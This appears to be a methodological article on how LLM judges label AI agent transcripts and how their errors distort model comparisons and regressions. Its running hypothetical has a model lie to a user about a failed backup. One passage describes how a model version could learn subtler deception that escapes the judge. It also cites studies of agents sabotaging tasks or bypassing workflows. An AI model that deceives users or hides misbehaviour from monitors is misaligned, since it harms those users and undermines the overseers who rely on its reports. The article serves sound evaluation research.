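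Norman and colleagues also repeated the judgments and showed each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, although its verdicts barely changed between runs (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99). Gemini 2.5 Flash was equally repeatable and 12.5 points off. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as repeatable but less than 4 points off, so consistency neither causes bias nor provides evidence against it.

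The study turned off or restricted every judge's reasoning where possible, and its newest judges date from March 2026. Later models, or the same models with more reasoning, might do better.

### Forty transcripts for Bloom

Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom's judge on its actual task. They picked 40 transcripts from across the range of scores, labelled them by hand and compared the human scores with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

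Forty transcripts leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard approximation first converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetric:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 1.29 for r = 0.86

Standard error of z ≈ √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)) = √(1.37 / 37) = 0.19

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. Both judges' scores clearly track the human scores to some extent, but the data are consistent with anything from a moderate to a very close match.

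The figures may also be too high for several reasons that the intervals don't account for. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of these same two models, which they acknowledge probably helped. Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 on these transcripts, and the top scorer in a small test is usually partly lucky. Choosing transcripts from across the whole range also makes a high correlation easier to achieve, because ranking a blatant case above a harmless one is easier than ordering 40 similar transcripts.

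The sample covered 12 behaviours with about three transcripts each, so the correlation can't show how reliable the judge is on any one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) shows how widely agreement can vary behind an overall figure. It tested how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis, and compared the majority vote of three judges with a human consensus. Kappa was 0.74 overall, but ranged from 0.34 on whether the chatbot embellished the user's beliefs to 0.97 on whether it failed to refer them to help.

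In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times. The Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably, especially without extended reasoning. Averaging five scores would remove much of GPT-5's random variation but wouldn't correct a mistake that a judge repeats every time, so consistency isn't necessarily a reason to prefer Claude.

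### Agreement on long agent transcripts

Several studies from 2026 compared language-model judges with human labellers on transcripts of AI agents' work, which can run to hundreds of steps. Agreement varied widely, and it seems to depend at least as much on how clearly the researchers defined the labels as on the length of the transcripts.

Judges agreed very closely with human labels on what an agent had finally done. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), one agent could ask another for a favour that bypassed the intended workflow. Two of the researchers labelled 50 such tasks from the raw transcripts and settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's labels. The judge's kappa against their labels was 0.97 for whether the other agent had carried out, approved, refused or ignored the request. It was 0.83 for whether a favour had been requested or volunteered, which takes more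 interpretation.

Classifying every step was much harder in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026). A judge and one human marked which kinds of activity appeared in each of 56 steps from eight transcripts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The sample is tiny, and with only one human labeller, we can't tell whether the judge was wrong or the categories were vague.

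People can agree about very long transcripts if the questions are specific enough. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, annotators marked which subgoal each step was aimed at and whether the step advanced or completed that subgoal. Reviewers labelled the steps before seeing the annotators' answers, and kappa between reviewers and annotators was at least 0.85 on every question.

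Long runs may still be a problem for judges in particular. Do and colleagues found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, and suspect that judges lose track of what an agent has used up over many steps. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 on whether an agent had read the right files, but only 0.37 on whether it had followed its instructions, which a judge can assess only by following the whole run. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, a judge that read the whole run agreed with people better than one that assessed the steps in parallel, which was too lenient.

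*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had four experts look for errors in long transcripts of agents working together, without knowing which model had produced them. On fabricated values, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, while the judge's kappa against their majority vote was 0.71. The paper attributes this to voting, which averages out differences in how strict each expert is. That is plausible, but it also means that comparing the same judge with one person, instead of a majority vote of four, might give a rather different kappa.

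### What researchers report, and how much agreement is enough

Many evaluations report no agreement figures. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related work, published between 2022 and 2026, and counted 26 that reported no chance-corrected statistic for agreement between raters. The count should be 31, because another five papers, which Caban lists separately, reported only percentage agreement, which isn't corrected for chance.

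Some of these omissions are not faults. Five of the 55 papers had no ratings to check, and others score agents with a fixed rule, such as whether code passes its tests, so there is no second rater to disagree. A fixed rule can still be consistently wrong. Caban gives the example of a rule that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris" and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". The survey's papers were chosen to illustrate different kinds of failure, so its percentages do not describe the field as a whole.

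Caban judged that the statistic was missing, incomplete or unsuitable in 80% of the papers, and had three language models code the same papers as a check. Caban and the models agreed well on which statistic each paper used (alpha = 0.83), but less well on whether the choice was a misuse (alpha = 0.55). The second figure is below the minimum Caban recommends for evaluations, so Caban puts more weight on the count of which statistics the papers used than on the 80%.

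The recommended minimums for alpha are 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 where the scores determine whether a model is released or complies with a regulation. The first comes from Krippendorff's guidance, and the other two are Caban's proposals. They are stricter than the scale researchers usually cite, on which anything above about 0.6 counts as "substantial". Its creators developed that scale for human raters in behavioural science.

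Such thresholds are hard to apply, as the developer's judge shows. Its score of 0.68 passes the first and narrowly fails the second, but with 200 transcripts the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.80, so the true score could be above or below either one. If only 5% of the transcripts were deceptive, the same judge would score about 0.39 and fail all three. A threshold for alpha or kappa can therefore be interpreted only alongside how common the behaviour is in the sample.

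### Does validity multiply?

Caban also uses agreement as one factor in the three-stage calculation described earlier, in which keeping 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal leaves 42%. In full, the model is:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the generated tasks match the intended ones, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ is how closely the judge agrees with a human reference. Caban presents this as "a conceptual model, not a proved mathematical proposition", and does not calculate a total for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups because none has a suitable value for V₃.

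The model assumes that the three stages fail independently. One way to test this is to treat each factor as the share of runs that a stage leaves sound. If the failures are independent, the share of runs that stay sound through all three stages is the product of the factors, 42%. That share rises to 70% if the failures overlap as much as possible and falls to 25% if no run has more than one failure. The product is therefore not an upper limit under this reading.

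There is reason to expect simulated users and judges to go wrong in the same conversations. Caban cites one study in which simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less well, and another in which judges' agreement with people varied across dialects. Caban discusses dependence between stages, but expects it to make matters worse than the product suggests when one company's models run all three.

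Errors can cancel out. If a pushy simulated owner raised version B's deception rate from 0.20 to 0.25, and the judge found 80% of the deception with no false alarms, the labelled rate would be 0.20, which is correct. The three factors are also in different units, and V₃ would change with the share of deceptive transcripts even if the judge stayed the same.

### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

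A single agreement figure for both versions does not show whether the judge's errors fall equally on A and B. The developer has 100 transcripts from each version, of which 30 of A's and 20 of B's are deceptive. The judge might correctly flag 24 of A's and 16 of B's, and wrongly flag another 7 and 8, for totals of 31 and 24. Or it might correctly flag 22 and 18, and wrongly flag another 3 and 12, for totals of 25 and 30. Kappa over all 200 transcripts is 0.68 in both cases, but in the second the judge's labels make B look more deceptive than A.

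*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so an evaluator can't generally measure them on one agent and apply them to another. A few researchers check each agent separately. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) compares its judge's labels with human labels for agents built on four models. For the agent built on GPT-5, the kappas were between 0.84 and 0.92.

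Agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that humans and the judge share. If the sign that a backup failed is buried in a long log, a tired rater and a language model may both miss it and label a false reassurance about the backup as honest, which would raise their agreement. Both can also make the same mistake by following a flawed definition. In the travel-planning experiment described earlier, human raters who applied the judge's instructions literally would also have counted a corrected error as a hallucination.

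One way round this is to test the judge on transcripts where the right answer is known in advance. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted faults into correct runs, so nobody had to label the transcripts. A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault. These faults did not change the reply, so the judge was reading the same text as in the correct runs, and its flags reflected only its rate of false alarms. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. But each fault affected only a single step, so a judge that catches them may still miss deception that builds up over a whole conversation.

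## How do labelling errors distort a comparison between models?

The developer's first judge missed a fifth of the deceptive transcripts. Suppose the developer rewrites the judge's prompt to catch more of them, and the new judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It misses only a tenth of the deceptive transcripts but wrongly flags a fifth of the honest ones. Youden's J is still 0.70.

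### From the true rate to the labelled rate

Every flagged transcript is either a deceptive one that the judge caught or an honest one that it flagged by mistake. The labelled rate is therefore:

labelled rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

A: 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

B: 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34

Both rates are too high. B's is further off, because B has more honest transcripts for the judge to flag wrongly. The equation can also take this form:

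labelled rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, 1 − specificity cancels when the developer subtracts B's rate from A's. The measured gap is then J times the true gap, or 0.07, the same as with the first judge. The two versions are in the right order as long as J is positive.

Lee and colleagues show that such a judge overstates every true rate below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 0.67 here, and understates every rate above it. This bias also affects release decisions. Suppose the developer will not release a version that deceives in more than 25% of runs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the equation to the limit, which raises it to 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.375. B passes because its labelled rate is 0.34, but would fail if the developer compared that rate directly with the 25% limit.

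Now suppose the judge recognises A's honest transcripts more often than B's, so that its specificity is 0.95 on A but still 0.8 on B. A's labelled rate falls to 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.305, while B's stays at 0.34. The judge makes fewer mistakes than before, yet the developer would conclude that B is more deceptive.

### Rare behaviours

False alarms do the most damage when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 2% of runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95:

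0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

The judge reports 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of its flags are false (0.049 of 0.067).

A second model that sabotages half as often, in 1% of runs, would have a labelled rate of 5.85%, so halving the sabotage rate would look like a reduction of about an eighth. A small difference in the judge's specificity between the two models could also reverse their order. If specificity were 0.96 on the first model instead of 0.95, that model's labelled rate would be 5.7%, and it would appear safer than the second.

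### Why more runs do not help

Evaluators often run more tests when a result is doubtful, but this can make them confident in a wrong conclusion. In the case where the judge has a higher specificity on A, and assuming the runs are independent, the labelled gap of −0.035 has a 95% interval of about −0.076 to 0.006 with 1,000 runs per version, so the developer can't be sure which version is worse. With 10,000 runs per version, the interval narrows to about −0.048 to −0.022, and the developer becomes confident that the wrong version is worse, because the true gap is +0.10.

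Extra runs reduce the chance variation in the labelled rates, but the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the new transcripts. Correcting the rates with human labels only partly solves this problem. Lee and colleagues show that with a very large number of runs, the uncertainty in a corrected rate depends only on the calibration set.

### Errors that average zero

A judge can even get the overall rate exactly right and still reverse the comparison. Let Z be 1 for a transcript from A and 0 for one from B, and let e be the judge's error on a transcript: 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. The bias in the gap is:

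Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z) = average error on A − average error on B

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to experiments in which language models stand in for human participants. In the paper's example, the average error is +δ/2 in one group and −δ/2 in the other. The errors cancel over the whole sample, but the difference between the groups shifts by δ.

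The same can happen with the backup transcripts. Suppose the judge misses 60 of A's 300 deceptive transcripts, wrongly flags 60 of B's 800 honest ones, and makes no other mistakes. It labels 94% of the 2,000 transcripts correctly and flags 500 as deceptive, which is the true number. But it flags 240 of A's transcripts and 260 of B's.

| Judge | A's labelled rate | B's labelled rate | Average error on A | Average error on B | Labelled gap |
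|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Same error rates on both | 0.41 | 0.34 | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Higher specificity on A | 0.305 | 0.34 | +0.005 | +0.14 | −0.035 |
| Errors cancel overall | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

In every row, the labelled gap is the true gap of 0.10 plus the average error on A minus the average error on B.

A less accurate judge can give the better comparison. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model. An annotator that mislabelled 15% of records at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Another was right about 94% of the time but missed 25% of the side effects among patients on the drug and only 1% among the others, and it gave an estimate of 0.37. A third was equally accurate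 but missed far more side effects among patients not on the drug, and it gave an estimate of 1.43.

### Do judges favour their own models?

The most studied cause of differential error is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own text or text from related models. It matters most when an evaluator compares models from different companies and one of those companies made the judge.

Counting how often a judge prefers its own model's answers is misleading, because those answers may be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of older open models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw answers it had written itself. The researchers first measured how much each judge favoured its own family over the others. Qwen looked strongly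 biased (16 percentage points) and Yi not at all, but these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

The researchers then kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Each judge therefore favoured its own family's answers by 7.6 points, and the average over all four families was 6.7. The effect did not shrink when they took account of human preferences on a subset of the comparisons.

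*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to much newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The figure was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. These figures are not a fair way to rank the judges, because a model whose answers already do well has little room to move them up. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97.

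Both studies mainly compare judges with one another, and the majority may be wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their review by physicians. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human scores as the standard instead. They collected nine models' answers to 596 prompts, then had three trained raters and the same nine models score each answer. They tested whether a judge gives its own answer a higher score than another model's answer that people rated equally, after allowing for how strict the judge is and how closely its scores follow the human ones. In one of their illustrations, people score two answers 0.5 each, and the judge scores its own 0.65 and the other 0.40, which is a self-preference of 0.25.

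In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B was harsher on itself than on others. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference between the leading models was also small. The method depends on the quality of the human scores, because it can count a real difference in quality as favouritism when the human scores miss that difference. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28).

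*PRIMEAPE* (2026) combines the two approaches. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most judge-model pairs.

Running code can provide a firmer standard for checking a judge's labels than people or other judges can. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Among the failures, they measured how often each judge wrongly marked a pass. GPT-5 made this error about 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it 1.8 times as often, and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high accuracy did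 not prevent differential error. On a test of following simple instructions, most judges also favoured their own outputs, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

### How much of this is favouritism?

A model tends to fail on questions that are hard for it, and it may also find the answers to these questions hard to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore repeated four earlier experiments with a control. They took all the comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the other answer, regardless of which one the judge had preferred. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's failed answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. If the judge preferred the replacement as often as it had preferred its own answer, self-preference was not the cause of its errors.

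Over 37,448 pairs, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. On a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 35.5% to 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero, while Qwen 2.5 72B's fell from 62% to a still substantial 19%. These are older models, but the same confusion could affect studies of newer ones. Pombal and colleagues partly addressed this problem by grouping programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's self-preference was still large in all but the easiest group.

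It is less clear how a judge could favour its own model without knowing who wrote the text, but familiarity may be one reason. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, which also suggests that the text matters more than knowing who wrote it.

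Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written answers, which left little writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Names can evidently matter on some tasks, so removing them from transcripts is still sensible.

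Most of these studies concern the quality of answers. The evidence on misbehaviour is thinner and more reassuring:

- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules in pursuit of a goal. Letting models judge their own runs would have changed 6 of 318 verdicts and left the ranking of models the same. However, each verdict is the median of several judges' scores, so one biased judge could rarely change it.
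- *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models go along with false theorems. Judges from OpenAI and xAI gave the models almost identical scores.

A judge may have less room for favouritism when it answers a narrow question about one transcript than when it picks the best of several answers. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly. But scoring runs separately does not rule out favouritism. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but much less strict with itself. It was also the only judge to rank itself first, largely because it gave Claude Opus 5 6.40, while the other two gave it 8.15 and 8.29.

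### Length, style and difficulty

Differential error can arise without any favouritism when one model's transcripts are harder to label than another's, or have features that bias the judge's labels.

A judge's preference for longer answers can distort a comparison, but it is not always an error, and an evaluator needs human labels to tell. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model had written it. In conversations with a simulated patient, the advantage was between 1.7 and 3 places. Longer answers may be more complete, and the researchers can't rule this out without the physicians' ratings. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had human scores and found that both judges and people scored longer answers higher. Once they took the human scores into account, the association between length and the judges' scores practically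 disappeared.

Unusual style can also mislead a judge. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that they sometimes rejected correct mathematical solutions with uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. They more often made the mistake of accepting wrong answers, which accounted for 60% to 65% of the best judges' errors.

The difficulty of the cases probably matters more for deception. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges with a basic prompt were right on 98% of the items in a "nearly agree" group but only 62% of those in an "ambiguous" group. Suppose the developer's judge catches 95% of blatant lies about backups and 55% of subtle evasions, whichever version produced them, and wrongly flags 10% of honest transcripts. A and a new version C both deceive in 30% of runs, but 80% of A's deceptions are blatant and only 20% of C's are:

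Sensitivity on A: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87

Sensitivity on C: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.63

The labelled rates are 0.33 for A and 0.26 for C. The developer sees a clear improvement, but C has only become better at hiding what it does. Training that penalises the deception a judge can detect could produce this result.

A model's ability relative to the judge's may also distort a comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated that of stronger ones. An evaluator who keeps the same judge for years might therefore understate how much new models have improved.

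### Do two versions of one model share error rates?

Much of this may not apply to A and B, because they are two versions of one model. Any bias towards the developer's models would affect both. If the developer had changed only a sampling setting or one line of the system prompt, the transcripts would probably also be similar in style and length. The judge's error rates might then be nearly equal for A and B, in which case the measured gap would be smaller than the true gap but in the same direction.

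This is plausible, but the developer should check it. A new line in the system prompt asking for brief answers could make every transcript shorter, and new training could change how a model deceives as well as how often. The developer can start by comparing the two versions' transcripts for length and for the kinds of deception they contain. It can also repeat the labelling with a judge from a different company, as *BrokenMath* did. If the gap changes, at least one judge has different error rates on the two versions, but if it stays the same, both judges may still be making the same mistake.

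With several judges and some human labels, the developer can test for favouritism more directly. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) first measures how far a judge scores one model's answer above or below that judge's average for all answers to the same question. It subtracts the same figure for the human rater to remove real differences in quality, then subtracts the average for judges from other families to remove anything about the answers that affects judges in general. The remainder is the judge's preference for its own family. The study found no clear preference for any of three families.

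The most direct check is to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each version, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends doing so for every pairing of model and judge. This takes many human labels. With the rewritten judge, a specificity 0.10 higher on A than on B would eliminate the labelled gap of 0.07. The developer's 100 human-labelled transcripts per version include about 70 honest ones from A and 80 from B, enough to estimate the difference in specificity only to within about ±0.13. Finding no significant difference would therefore not show that the labelled order of A and B is reliable.

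Narrowing that margin to 0.05 would take about 490 honest transcripts from each version, or roughly 700 random transcripts from A and 610 from B. But human labels on that many transcripts would also measure the true gap of 0.10 to within about 0.05, without any judge. So thorough checking makes little sense for a single comparison, but more if the developer plans to compare many small changes to the same model and has reason to think the error rates will stay the same.

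## What goes wrong when automated labels are put into a regression?

When a developer changes several settings at once, comparing two rates mixes the effects of all the changes. The usual tool for separating them is *regression*, which estimates how an outcome differs with each predictor while the others stay the same.

Suppose the developer runs versions A and B with an old and a new system prompt, and with a low and a high reasoning budget. The backup fails the first time, as before, but now a second attempt would succeed, and the tool log shows whether the target made one. The developer wants to know why some runs end without a backup:

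no backup = b₀ + b₁ × version B + b₂ × new prompt + b₃ × high budget + b₄ × deceived + residual

Each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the residual is the part of the outcome that the predictors don't explain. Each coefficient is therefore a difference in the share of runs that end without a backup. b₁ compares B with A among runs with the same prompt, budget and answer on deception, and b₂ and b₃ make the equivalent comparisons for the prompt and the budget. b₄ is meant to measure how much more often the backup stays missing when the target has deceived the owner. It need not be a causal effect, since a target that has given up on the backup may be more likely to lie about it.

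The developer chose the version, prompt and budget, and software recorded the outcome. The judge supplied only the predictor "deceived". If the judge had labelled the outcome instead, its errors would shift the coefficients as the previous section described. Errors in a predictor distort the results differently, and often more severely.

### A judge that is 82% accurate can halve an effect

If 200 of 1,000 transcripts from B are deceptive, the rewritten judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, flags 180 deceptive transcripts and 160 honest ones. It clears the other 20 deceptive transcripts and 640 honest ones. It therefore labels 820 transcripts correctly, an accuracy of 82%.

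Of the 340 flagged transcripts, only 180 are deceptive, so the *positive predictive value* (PPV, another name for precision) is 0.53. Of the 660 cleared transcripts, 640 are honest, so the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is 0.97.

Suppose that 60% of deceptive runs and 20% of honest runs end without a backup, a true difference of 0.40. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the outcome, the developer will see:

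Flagged: 0.53 × 0.60 + 0.47 × 0.20 = 0.41

Cleared: 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.20 = 0.21

The difference is 0.20, half the true one. In general:

estimated effect = true effect × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The factor here is 0.53 + 0.97 − 1, or 0.50. It depends on how common the behaviour is, even when the judge stays the same:

| Transcripts that are deceptive | Accuracy | PPV | NPV | Factor | Estimate of a true effect of 0.40 |
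|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 80.5% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Youden's J is 0.70 in every row. A developer who ran the regression separately for each version would estimate an effect of about 0.24 for A, which deceives in 30% of runs, and 0.20 for B. Deception would seem to matter more in A, although the true effect is the same in both.

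### Errors that go with the outcome

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) shows how random labelling errors can weaken an estimated relationship, using simulated scores for the specificity of students' goals. Random errors in the scores cut the estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29, but adding one point to every score left it at 0.49. Results like these illustrate why researchers often assume that labelling errors can only weaken a relationship.

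Yes-or-no labels don't allow such a harmless shift. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) points out that their error always depends on the truth, because a wrongly labelled 1 must be a 0 and the reverse. The error may also depend on the outcome. Suppose the judge treats a missing backup at the end of a transcript as a sign of deception. It still flags 160 honest transcripts, but 120 of them now come from the 160 honest runs that ended without a backup. The estimated effect becomes 0.59. If all 160 false alarms instead fall on runs where the target later repaired the backup, perhaps because the judge reads "I've now rerun it" as a confession, the estimate is 0.06. The judge has the same accuracy (82%), sensitivity and specificity in both cases.

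Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, provide a general framework for this problem. They start from the measurement a researcher would make if time and money were no object, such as reading every document carefully, and ask when a model's label can replace it. For a single labelled predictor, their result is:

estimated effect = true effect × λ₁ + λ₂

Here λ₁ is the slope from regressing the true label on the automated one, which for yes-or-no labels is PPV + NPV − 1. λ₂ measures how the automated label is associated with the part of the outcome that the true label doesn't explain. With a true effect of 0.40 and λ₁ of 0.50, λ₂ is zero when the judge's errors are unrelated to the outcome, 0.39 when missing backups make the judge more likely to flag a case, and −0.14 when repairs do. An accuracy figure gives no information about λ₂. Ludwig and colleagues prove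 that an automated label is safe in every regression a researcher might run only if it always matches the careful measurement.

Their main example uses headlines from 2019 about some 6,000 traded companies. Five GPT models, each with nine prompts, labelled every headline as good, bad or neutral news for the company, and the researchers regressed the company's later share returns on the labels. Across the combinations of model and prompt, the coefficient on good news for ten-day returns ranged from −1.58 at the 5th percentile to 1.19 at the 95th. The labels may not account for all of this spread, because the regressions also included each model's rating of how big the news was and let the effect of the label vary with that rating. Still, a researcher who had tried only one prompt would not have known that another could reverse the result.

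In a second example, the researchers could compare results from model labels with results from human labels, because trained people had already labelled the policy topic of 10,000 bills in the US Congress. In these regressions, the label was the outcome variable. A 95% interval should contain the result from the human labels 95% of the time. In the median regression, intervals based on GPT-4o's labels did so 92% of the time, and those based on labels from the newer GPT-5-nano did so 78% of the time. In the worst 5% of cases, coverage for GPT-5-nano fell below 40%.

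Neither example concerns AI behaviour, but judges' errors may well correlate with features of a transcript that also predict the outcome. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that cues about prestige shifted a model's labels by 12 to 13 points, and changes in context shifted them by 69 to 85 points. It warns that such errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship.

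### Intervals of the right width in the wrong place

The main problem with labelling error is that it biases the regression estimate, which reporting wider intervals does not correct. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* for regressions in which a predictor comes from a machine-learning model with a small error rate. In large samples, the usual standard errors are about right, but the confidence interval is centred on a biased estimate.

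In one of their simulations, with 25,000 observations, a true effect of 2 and only 1.2% of the labels wrong, the 95% intervals contained the true effect about 5% of the time. With the behaviour present in 54% of cases, as in the simulation, the formula above gives a factor of about 0.976, so the estimate settles near 1.95. The interval reaches only about 0.03 either side of that, so it usually misses the true effect. With 1,000 observations the bias would be the same, but the interval would reach about 0.14 either side and contain the true effect nearly 90% of the time.

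Battaglia and colleagues' real example is a model that labels whether the work in a job advertisement can be remote. It made 73 mistakes on a test set of 4,050 advertisements. They regressed advertised wages on this label within each occupation, using nearly 1.3 million advertisements. The average size of the coefficient was 0.226 without a correction for labelling error and 0.337 with one. Only 17% of the uncorrected coefficients fell inside the corrected 95% intervals. A likely reason is that remote work is rare in many occupations, so false positives make up much of the "remote" group, as in the last row of the table. But the correction seems to assume the same false-positive rate in every occupation, so the corrected figures may also be inaccurate.

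The problem is worse now that automated evaluations can produce samples of this size cheaply. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on raw judge scores as part of the status quo in AI evaluation, along with reporting no uncertainty.

### An error in a control variable spreads to other coefficients

A developer may include a labelled variable only to make a comparison fair. Battaglia and colleagues show that errors in its labels bias the coefficients of other predictors correlated with it, even when those predictors are measured perfectly.

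Suppose the developer has stored runs from two earlier tests, one for each system prompt. The business owner was in a hurry in 60% of the runs with the old prompt and 20% of those with the new one. The prompt itself makes no difference, because the target deceives 50% of hurried owners and 10% of patient ones with either prompt. But the overall deception rates are 34% with the old prompt and 18% with the new one, so the new prompt appears to reduce deception by 16 percentage points.

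Controlling for whether the owner was really in a hurry would bring the difference to zero. But if the judge labels hurry with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the regression still shows a reduction of 0.09, even with perfect labels for deception. This is because the regression treats all runs labelled "hurried" as alike, although the owner was really in a hurry in 87% of those with the old prompt and 53% of those with the new prompt.

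Running both prompts on the same scenarios prevents this, because hurry is then equally common under both. If the judge's error rates are also equal under both prompts, measuring hurry badly as a control does not distort b₂.

### One judge for both the outcome and the predictor

The developer might also have the judge answer all its questions about a transcript in one pass. Suppose the judge decides, for each of 1,000 transcripts, whether the target deceived the owner and whether it was careless with the owner's files. Each behaviour occurs in 20% of the transcripts, and the two are unrelated.

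In half the transcripts the target writes curtly. Curtness is unrelated to either behaviour, but it makes the judge give a false alarm on 40% of the cases it should clear, separately for each question. In the other half the judge gives no false alarms. Its sensitivity is 0.9 throughout, so on either question alone it looks like the earlier judge with a specificity of 0.8. But it flags deception in 42% of the transcripts it labels careless and 30% of the rest. The difference of 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 18, comes entirely from the judge's errors on curt transcripts.

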